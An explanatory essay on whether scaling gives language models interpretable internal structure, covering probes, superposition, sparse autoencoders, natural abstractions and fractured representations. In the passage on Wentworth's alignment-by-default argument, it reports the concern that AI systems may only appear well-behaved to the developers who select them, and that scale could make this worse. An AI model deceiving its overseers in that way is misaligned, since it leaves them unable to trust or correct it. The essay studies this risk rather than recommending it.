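# Does scale alone give large models interpretable structure, and where does scaling stop helping?

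## What is being scaled, and what counts as interpretable structure

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers start these numbers at random, then run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of a text. The procedure contains no instruction to learn grammar, geography or the difference between a true statement and a false one. Researchers who examine the trained network nevertheless find internal activity that tracks such things, and the study of that activity is called interpretability. Models have also grown enormously, and researchers disagree about how much their size explains this activity, partly because the terms "scale" and "structure" are used loosely.

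Scale refers to the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), the amount of training data (text counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words), and the computation used in training (the number of arithmetic operations). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives computation as proportional to parameters times data, so doubling both takes about four times as much computation. A larger network can store more, while a larger dataset provides more examples of each thing and includes more rare things.

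Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. When parameters, data and computation grow together, the loss falls smoothly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the fall as a power law over many orders of magnitude, which means that each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about the same proportion. The power law for any one of these quantities holds only while the other two are not the bottleneck, so a huge network trained on little text soon stops gaining from more parameters.

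The loss depends only on the predictions, so two networks that make identical predictions have the same loss even if one is orderly inside and the other is disorganized. The smooth loss curve, one of the most regular findings in the field, is therefore not by itself evidence that anything inside the networks has improved.

### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and replace each token with a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between positions, so the list for "bank" can take in information from "river" two words earlier. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then reworks the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the list as a shared channel in their survey of interpretability,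 *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Every component reads from the list and adds its output to it, so the list at any depth is the starting list plus everything added since. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Together, the activations for an input form the network's representation of it. A list of 4,000 activations can usefully be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in that space. To measure how strongly the property is present, one multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results.

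"Usually" is needed there because some concepts seem to lie along curves or spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat directions as only an approximation, though a good one. They also count something as a feature only if changing it changes the model's behaviour, which is a stricter test than many others use. The looser definition, which requires only that the model encode the feature, is more convenient when influence on behaviour is itself in dispute.

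The standard tool for finding such a direction is the probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. To find a direction for tense, a researcher runs sentences of known tense through the unaltered model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to sort them into past and present. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the tense is readable from the activations. The classifier is kept simple because a powerful one can work out the answer for itself. One check that Barez and colleagues recommend is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that probes that look for more complicated patterns sometimes recover grammatical structure that a linear probe misses.

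### Three features in two dimensions

Some features have a neuron, a single unit of the network, to themselves, but a neuron can also respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

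Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how networks small enough to draw can store more features than they have dimensions. Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features, which are whether a text is in French, is about chess, or is computer code. Three directions in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If the features are equally rare and equally important, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with French at (1, 0), chess at (−0.5, 0.87) and code at (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which for French and chess is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The other two pairs have the same overlap. A French text, stored as (1, 0), therefore scores 1 on the French direction and −0.5 on each of the others.

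That disturbance is called interference. The toy networks end with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This step removes the interference completely for a text with one feature, but not for a text with several.

| Features in the text | Stored as | Read back (French, chess, code) | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
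| French, chess and code | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When French, chess and code share two dimensions, a French text about chess has both its features recovered at half strength, and a chess program with French comments has none of its three recovered. How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each feature occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the texts with any of the three has more than one. If each occurred in half of all texts, the figure would be four in seven, and the network would do better to give two features their own dimensions and drop the third. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest.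 When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The trade-off is much better in real models, which have thousands of dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Features can also overlap because their concepts are related, and not only because space is limited. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions, where the hand-game features overlap with one another, as do the coin features, but the two groups stay separate.

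All this is well established for toy networks, but for large language models superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. A neuron that responds to several features does not prove it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training would favour the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

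If features do overlap, a second network can be trained to separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as entries in a large dictionary of directions, then reconstructs the original activations from those entries. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total size of the entries, so that only a few entries are active at a time. In the triangle, the point (1, 0) equals one unit of French. It also equals two units of French plus one of chess and one of code, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The penalty favours the first description because its total is one rather than four. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using eight billion recorded activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail and found its typical entry much easier to interpret than a neuron.

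The same penalty can also favour a dictionary entry that the network never had. French and chess add up to a point exactly one unit from the centre, so a dictionary with a spare entry can use it for "French chess" and describe French chess texts with one unit instead of two. Something similar may happen in practice. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same sparse autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the entries match. A dictionary is best regarded as one possible description of the activations.

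### Four questions in place of one

The claim that a large model "has" the concept of tense, danger or truth could mean that a probe or some other method can recover the concept from the activations, or that the concept is organised cleanly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call the clean case a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one representation and independent concepts stay separate. With the opposite, a fractured entangled representation, a model might do arithmetic with one mechanism in physics and another in calculus, or changing the hair colour in an image generator might also change the leaves in the background. Showing that a concept is present doesn't show which kind of representation the model has. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, also separate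 which concepts a model encodes from the structure that encodes them. Their example is the sequence 2, 1, 7, which contains the same digits as 2, 7, 1, so a model that has to reverse it must represent the order as well as the digits.

Another question is whether people can read the concept, that is, identify it, name it and check the name against what the model does. A network could have a well-organised concept that no human language has a word for. The last question is whether the concept governs behaviour. The test is to intervene on the representation and see whether the output changes as expected.

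The gap between presence and behaviour is the easiest to demonstrate. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still recover tense from the trained models with about 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well as on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training. When the word representations started at random instead, probe accuracy was only 60 to 63 percent.

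In a more recent case, the model did need the information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a language model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered YES to every one. A probe on its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time, on logical structures that the probe had not met in training. Most of this information was also present in the model's own scores for YES and NO, and the difference between them ranked the conclusions correctly 89 percent of the time. The model always answered YES because its score for YES was always higher, and moving the threshold for answering YES raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a sibling model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had almost no advantage over the model's own scores. A gap between probe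 and answer can therefore have a simple cause, and it is worth checking for one before concluding that a model cannot use what it encodes.

Intervention gives a more direct answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the same sparse autoencoder features by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to them. Twelve features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing sixteen shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for sixteen features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for sixteen random ones. The gap was smaller on statements kept out of the ranking, at 12 percent against 8.5, so the features that only the probe relied on do have some effect, but they are a poor guide to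 what changes the answer.

Larger size does not obviously close this gap. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a relation between concepts could be both read and used for steering fairly well in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3 with 14 billion, it could often be read but not used for steering. The models come from different families, so the difference cannot be attributed to size. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, some image regions influence the count although a probe can barely read it there. In the last layer, a probe reads the count easily from some regions, but changing them does not affect it. An answer to one of the four questions therefore does not settle the others, and each needs its own evidence.

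There are three views of what scaling does for a model's internal structure. The first is the hope that more data and computation are enough for good representations to develop on their own. Kumar and colleagues call this representational optimism and do not share it. They suspect that scale improves results but may leave the underlying representations fractured and entangled. The third view is that concepts emerge with scale and people can often find them, but that finding a concept does not give people control over what the model does.

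## The view that scale is enough for good concepts

One of the clearest and oldest cases for the hopeful view comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), researchers at the AI company OpenAI, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters of text. They gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network was a variant of the LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it in a fixed list of numbers, called units. This one had 4,096 units and took a month to train on four graphics processors.

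The researchers then trained a probe on the 4,096 units to judge sentiment (whether the writer was pleased or displeased). On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe got 91.8 percent right. The previous best was 90.2 percent, from a combination of thirty models. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), adds that eleven labelled examples were enough to match an earlier network trained on 6,920.

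The probe used few of the units, and one unit carried almost all the information about sentiment. A cutoff on that unit alone classified 92.30 percent of longer IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit's value at 1, the network wrote favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it wrote unfavourable ones, though some of these contained a favourable sentence. So people could find the concept, name it and use it to change the output. Radford and colleagues call the unit "disentangled", but they showed sample texts and did not measure what else changed when they fixed its value.

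It is less clear how much of this was due to scale. Radford and colleagues say that such features appear given enough capacity, data and computation, and OpenAI believed this was a general property of certain large networks that predict the next step in their input. But the paper reports the sentiment unit at only one network size. Sutskever later said that the unit appeared when the network grew from 500 units to 4,000, and suggested that a larger network starts to model meaning once there is no more grammar to model. Radford and colleagues also offer explanations unrelated to size. Sentiment is unusually helpful for predicting the words of a review, and the LSTM's arithmetic treats each unit separately, which may make it more likely that a single unit represents a concept.

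The results were weaker on long documents and on text unlike product reviews. With reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, ten thousand times as many labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22 percent. This was slightly below the accuracy of a simple classifier that counts short sequences of words. The researchers suspected that the network's summary of a long review mostly reflected the last few sentences, and that it had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from Amazon reviews. The network also did badly at comparing the meanings of image captions. The researchers' proposed remedies included a larger model and a wider mix of text, but the kind of data mattered as well as the amount, and they thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to capture the exact sentiment of a product review.

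### Why better prediction might require concepts

Sutskever made the general argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. People's thoughts and feelings shape what they write, so a network that predicts their writing well enough must capture something about those thoughts and feelings. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example on the same podcast (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, 2023). Mary leaves an object in a room, and Chuck removes it without her seeing. To predict a sentence about what Mary thinks, a model has to keep track of what she knows as well as where the object is.

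Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives rough numbers for this argument. Branwen measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options. A model that has learned nothing about text has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, the text can sound human for a few sentences, though the loss for people is lower still, at about 0.7.

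Most of the fall in loss comes from learning things that nobody would call understanding. Suppose a model cannot tell whether "Janelle" should be followed by "he" or "she". Each guess adds one bit to its loss, so if it has to guess once in a sentence of 70 characters, the average rises by only about 0.014 bits per character. Errors about whether someone in a story is still alive add even less, because they are rarer. The argument is therefore that the last small improvements in loss require the deepest concepts.

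The same arithmetic also gives reason for doubt, because a concept that improves prediction so little provides only a weak training signal. Branwen admits that the argument had "never struck me as convincing" before the results came in. Learning logic this way might have required more text than exists, or the networks might have gone on absorbing surface facts indefinitely. Similarly, if scaling ever stopped working for reasons of principle, Amodei's explanation would be that the loss gives too much weight to common, superficial tokens and too little to the rare ones that matter.

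A network might also lower its loss by memorising, with no concepts at all. Branwen argues that memorising eventually takes too much space. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it needs for a general method of addition. A network that meets only sums of two numbers below 100 can store all 10,000 of them. For numbers below 10,000 there are 100 million sums, and the general method takes far less space. Networks tend to pick up memorised answers and superficial cues first because these are quick to learn, and with a small or repetitive dataset they may never get past them. More varied data makes these shortcuts fail. On this account, the amount of data matters mainly because it brings variety, and a larger network trained on the same narrow text could just memorise more of it.

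In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei describes what extra capacity adds. He says language has a few very common patterns, such as frequent words and basic sentence structure, and a long tail of rarer, more complex ones. He compares the tail to a kind of electrical noise whose strength is inversely proportional to its frequency. In his account, a tiny network learns that a sentence needs a noun and a verb, but not which ones make sense together. A slightly larger one writes good sentences but poor paragraphs.

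A simple calculation shows why such a tail would produce steady gains. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, the second half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. A network that has learned the ten most common patterns covers 30 percent of all occurrences. With a hundred it covers 53 percent, and with a thousand 76 percent, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The other 9,000 patterns share the remaining 24 percent, so each barely affects the loss. Amodei calls the idea that human ideas follow such a distribution "pure speculation", and said in 2023 that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why scaling is so smooth. Even if the account is right, it covers which patterns a network learns and in what order, but not how the network stores them.

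Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis combines these ideas. On this view, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under the weak scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributes to the AI company DeepMind, researchers must invent each component of intelligence before they can scale it. The main evidence for the strong hypothesis was OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, and its loss kept falling along the predicted curve where Branwen had expected it to bend. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen judged that the hypothesis had held up.

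This is strong evidence about performance but not about internal organisation. *The Scaling Hypothesis* does claim that, given enough data and computation, larger models will come to separate what they perceive into meaningful dimensions. It cites StyleGAN, an image generator that represented different properties separately once one part of the network was deep enough. That is much less evidence than there is for the loss curves.

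### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Nothing so far explains why a network's concepts should resemble human ones, since a network might divide up the world in some unfamiliar way and predict just as well. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the world itself limits how a network will divide it up. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no practical difference to someone on the other side of a field, because random disturbances in between wipe out their effects. The information that does matter at a distance fits into a much shorter summary. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that most physical systems have such summaries, that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones.

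Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) explains why a network would use these concepts. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest very well without containing anything simple that stands for "tree". Real networks cannot pass that much information around, so they need summaries. This complicates the view that scale alone is enough. Better prediction requires a network to capture more of the world, but the need to summarise comes from the network's limits, and a network with unlimited capacity would not have that need. Wentworth expects real systems to remain far from that point for the foreseeable future.

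Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the hypothesis into a theorem. Two agents make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but each uses its own internal variable to explain them. The theorem requires each agent's variable, Λ, to account for everything that connects the observations. Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

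The first agent wants a guarantee that the second agent's variable, whatever it is, determines the first agent's variable Λ. The theorem shows that this guarantee holds exactly when each observation alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Their standard example is temperature. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, the temperature explains everything two separate regions have in common, and measuring either region reveals it. Any variable that explains the connection between the regions must therefore contain the temperature, because information that both regions share has to pass through it. The converse also has a short proof. The second agent could use a complete description of one region as its variable, since this too explains the connection. If the first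 agent's concept could not be worked out from that region alone, the second agent would not have it.

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two yes-or-no observations, each as likely to be yes as no, agree nine times out of ten. Nothing about one can be inferred with certainty from the other, so no concept that explains their agreement can be read exactly from each. The theorem allows for approximation, but here the approximation is poor. If the first observation serves as the concept, someone who knows only the second is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1.

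Size does not appear in the theorem, which assumes that the agents already make the same predictions. Scale can help only by bringing models closer to that agreement. The theorem also guarantees that one agent's concept can be computed from the other's variable, but not that the computation is simple. A model that stored temperature in several tangled pieces would still satisfy it. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn words from a few examples, that engineers can merge parts of different networks, and that some research finds that different models' representations become more alike, an idea called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

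### Three forms of the view

"Scale is enough" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The labels in the table do not refer to Branwen's strong and weak scaling hypotheses.

| Form | What it claims | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Useful concepts appear without anyone training for them | Larger models with more varied data encode more concepts, and the common ones come first | Larger models encode no more concepts than small ones, or probes do equally well on untrained networks |
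| Medium | The concepts are clean, and different models share them | Changing a concept's representation has the same effect in every context and disturbs little else; simple translations connect different models | Large models keep several separate versions of one concept, or equally good models have concepts that do not translate |
| Strong | Good behaviour follows from good concepts | Models with a clear concept of honesty or human values act on it after little extra training | Models encode such a concept well and still act against it |

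The sentiment unit is good evidence that models can learn useful concepts without being trained specifically to learn them. This weak form of the view is hard to test more widely because its supporters can blame any missing concept on insufficient scale. A fair test would need a prediction of the size at which the concept should appear, and Amodei says nobody can make one. Researchers can sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but they find it very hard to predict when a model will learn arithmetic or programming. The order in which concepts appear is easier to test. If models regularly learned rare concepts before common ones that were no harder to learn, that would be strong evidence against the long-tail account.

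The medium form is more plausible for some concepts than for others. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, which any observer can study. The concept of justice also depends on human instincts and history, and people from different cultures disagree about it even though their brains are much the same. Training on human writing would still push a model toward the human concept, because that concept helps predict what people write. Agreement between two language models is therefore weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it looks, since both may have learned the concept from the same writers. Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data would be more convincing.

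Even Wentworth thinks the strong form is unlikely to be true. *Alignment By Default* gives about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Developers would then train such a system further on data about what people want. These data are always an imperfect stand-in for people's values, and the hope is that the system will use the representation it already has because this is the easiest way to fit the data. Wentworth warns that there may be no data good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of how people collected them, and puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent if the representation exists. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with Wentworth's overall figure of about 10 percent, which falls to perhaps half that in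 the long run. Wentworth most expects deception to cause the failure, because developers who keep whichever systems seem to behave well will also keep those that only look that way. Scale could make this worse, since a more capable system is better at modelling the people who judge it.

Amodei, a prominent proponent of scaling, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that alignment and values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale", because predicting text teaches a model about the world but does not determine what it should value. Training rewards a model equally for continuing an honest letter honestly and a swindler's letter dishonestly.

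## The view that scale improves results but not what is inside

Kumar and colleagues propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, that training a network toward one fixed objective tends to produce disorderly representations, however well the network performs. If so, more parameters and data could lower the loss just by adding more redundant pieces. The main evidence comes from networks so small that a person can inspect everything they compute.

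### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw fifteen pictures, chose one or more, and received altered offspring. Visitors could publish the results for others to continue breeding. There was no overall target, but over many generations abstract blobs evolved into recognisable butterflies, apples and a skull.

Each picture came from its own small neural network, which drew it one pixel at a time. The network took a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the pixel's colour. To create offspring, an algorithm called NEAT altered the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) and occasionally added a neuron or a connection, so the networks began small and grew.

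The picture therefore shows the network's response to every input it can receive. Colouring each pixel by the activation of one neuron inside the network shows that neuron's response in the same way. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with standard layers. They then trained a network with the same layout from random weights, using gradient descent, the standard training procedure. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, its skull looked the same as the original. Because the layout could represent the evolved solution, any disorder in the trained network came from how it learned.

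The neurons of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show an asymmetrical patchwork of fine patterns, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final output, after twelve layers without symmetry. The contrast is clear, though the researchers judged it by eye, without the kind of controlled human tests that exist for single units in larger vision models.

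They also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, and the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture with no obvious meaning and usually breaks the symmetry. The network evolved to draw an apple has a weight that only swings the stem. In the network trained to draw the same apple, weights that change the apple's size also change the stem, and the stem's colour shifts with the background.

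The trained skull is fractured because separate computations produce its left and right sides, although one computation could serve both. As a result, a change to one side does not carry over to the other. The trained apple is entangled because a single weight affects both the stem and the background. The evolved skull is unified because it stores the pattern shared by both sides once and uses it twice. It is also factored, because the mouth can change without the eyes changing. A network can be unified without being factored, and vice versa.

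Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning explains much of the difference. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, before anything looked like a face, and every later picture inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent was trained directly on the finished skull and learned the two sides separately. It is a reasonable guess that language models have a similar problem with arithmetic and calculus, because they are trained on both at once. A model that cannot yet add reliably might learn makeshift arithmetic that works only inside calculus problems.

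### From the skull to language models

In their best-known example from a language model, they told GPT-3 that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things that was. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. If GPT-3 had used the same method of addition for both questions, the kind of object should not have mattered.

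GPT-4 gets both sums right, and Kumar and colleagues admit that there are two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have come to use one method of addition for all objects, or it may have been trained on so many more examples that its separate methods all work, in which case the errors have gone but the fracture remains. The paper warns in one passage that the fracture may still be there, but says in another that GPT-4 "seems to have experienced holistic unification".

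Giving GPT-4 more sums would not settle whether it uses the same components to add pencils and chickens, because correct answers don't show how it produced them, just as the finished skull doesn't show how a network drew it. A better test would be to find the components that GPT-4 uses to add pencils, disable them, and see whether it can still add chickens. Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in its data and training as well as its size.

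In tests in April 2025, GPT-4o failed in similar ways. It could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because there were only a few trials of each task and the word task has a constraint that the number task lacks, since replacement words have to fit the grammar of the sentence.

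Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more data would repair fractured representations. They imagine training one network on images of two skulls, then four, then trillions. The network might eventually learn that all skulls are roughly symmetric, or it might just acquire more fractured pieces while its loss falls. They argue that more data offers little hope for subjects with few examples, such as new scientific ideas, where they expect the damage to be worst. A model that regularly made discoveries in such subjects would be evidence against that prediction, though its representations could still be fractured.

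### Othello and addition

Optimists and sceptics both cite a model that learned the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned from lists of moves without seeing a board or the rules. It has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99 percent of the model's predicted moves are legal.

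A probe can recover the state of the board from the model's activations. The original study needed a nonlinear probe, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works if it labels each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When the original study altered the activations to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the board state in the activations influences what the model does.

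For optimists, this is a clear case of a network learning about the world behind its data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow that calls out only legal moves, and so must be keeping track of the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result to seven language models trained on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

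Kumar and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. Researchers who analyzed the model found many narrow rules, each tied to a few squares. In one, if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would use one rule for the whole board, looking outward from the new disc in every direction. The model needs other versions of its rule for other squares, and this version can be wrong because the move to A4 might have trapped discs in its column but none in its row. The researchers could not rule out that the model had also learned a compact general method, but they thought it more likely that the model relied on the narrow rules alone.

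These findings are compatible, since a collection of narrow rules can produce a tidy, readable board. A game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers, so it cannot replay the game at one move per layer. Applying many narrow rules at once may be close to the best it can do.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the linear probe worked even on a model with a single layer, so a readable board does not require a large network. Knowing whether larger models use fewer and more general rules would be more relevant to the dispute, but a probe's accuracy doesn't measure that.

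General-purpose language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identified the neurons that matter for arithmetic and sorted them by the patterns they respond to. It found a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that together give the right answer, rather than one general method. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude adding 36 and 59. Claude partly relied on a rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 is around 92. The answer must end in 5 because 6 + 9 does, and the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

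*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* covers models as large as Llama3-70B, which has about ten times as many parameters as Pythia-6.9B, also in the paper. This is some evidence that heuristics do not vanish with size. But the account is incomplete, because the researchers could not match some of the important neurons to any heuristic. Those neurons might follow other rough rules or belong to something more general.

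Models may also add using a more regular mechanism. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) is part of a line of work in which models represent numbers partly as angles. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, as on a dial, and the same operation works for every pair. A neuron that responds only to answers near 95 could implement a separate rough rule or be one of many neurons that decode the angle, so the two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism.

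Arithmetic also shows why it helps to distinguish "unified" from "factored". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which removing a small set of neurons badly damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unharmed. Arithmetic in these models is therefore fairly well separated from other abilities, even though it may consist of many pieces.

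### Objections to the skull experiment

Producing one picture is a very limited test. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for the butterfly and the apple, and with the simpler type of neuron common in modern networks, but each network still produced only one picture. Learning that skulls in general are symmetric would not help such a network. The same regularities recur in millions of different sentences in a language model's training data, so reusing one mechanism helps it much more. The experiment is good evidence that correct output does not guarantee orderly internal structure, but it is not good evidence that scale fails to help, because it did not vary the size of the network.

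Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, varied the size of networks that draw these pictures. They altered each weight slightly and asked a model that can interpret images whether the result still showed, for example, a skull. A network's score was the share of weights for which it did. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly with fewer or more. The score also depended on which connections the network had. Removing neurons that nearly duplicated others, then retraining, gave scores above zero, while networks shrunk to the same size by three standard methods all scored zero.

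They also argue that greater width makes orderly solutions rarer. A wide network has many more ways to draw the same picture, and only a shrinking share of them are orderly. For a picture built from P parts, in a network with L layers of W neurons each, they give this upper limit on the share:

W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

With four parts and three layers, making a wide network ten times wider lowers the limit by a factor of about 10,000. The paper concludes from this that scaling alone tends to give fractured solutions.

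That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. With three parts and two layers, the formula gives a limit close to 1 for wide networks, which rules out nothing. More importantly, Do and colleagues point out that orderly solutions can be rare and still be the ones that training finds, and they give reasons why gradient descent should favour such solutions. Their score also has a weakness, because a weight that does nothing passes the test. The result for depth is more convincing, but it comes from small networks that each draw one picture.

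Another objection is that people chose the evolved networks. Picbreeder's visitors probably liked symmetrical pictures, so the evolved skull benefited from a long series of human judgements that had no part in gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues agree that people are drawn to regularity. They point to an earlier experiment in which NEAT evolved networks toward Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no visitors choosing. These networks were much larger than the originals, which hints at fracture, so NEAT alone is probably not enough to prevent it. But the experiment both removed human choice and imposed a target, so it cannot show which change mattered.

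Replacing the visitors with something else could help separate the two. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI agents choose the pictures. The project was designed to recreate the conditions for open-ended discovery, not the quality of the networks' representations, so it does not yet answer the objection. The agents also learned from human pictures and writing, so they may share some of our taste for symmetry.

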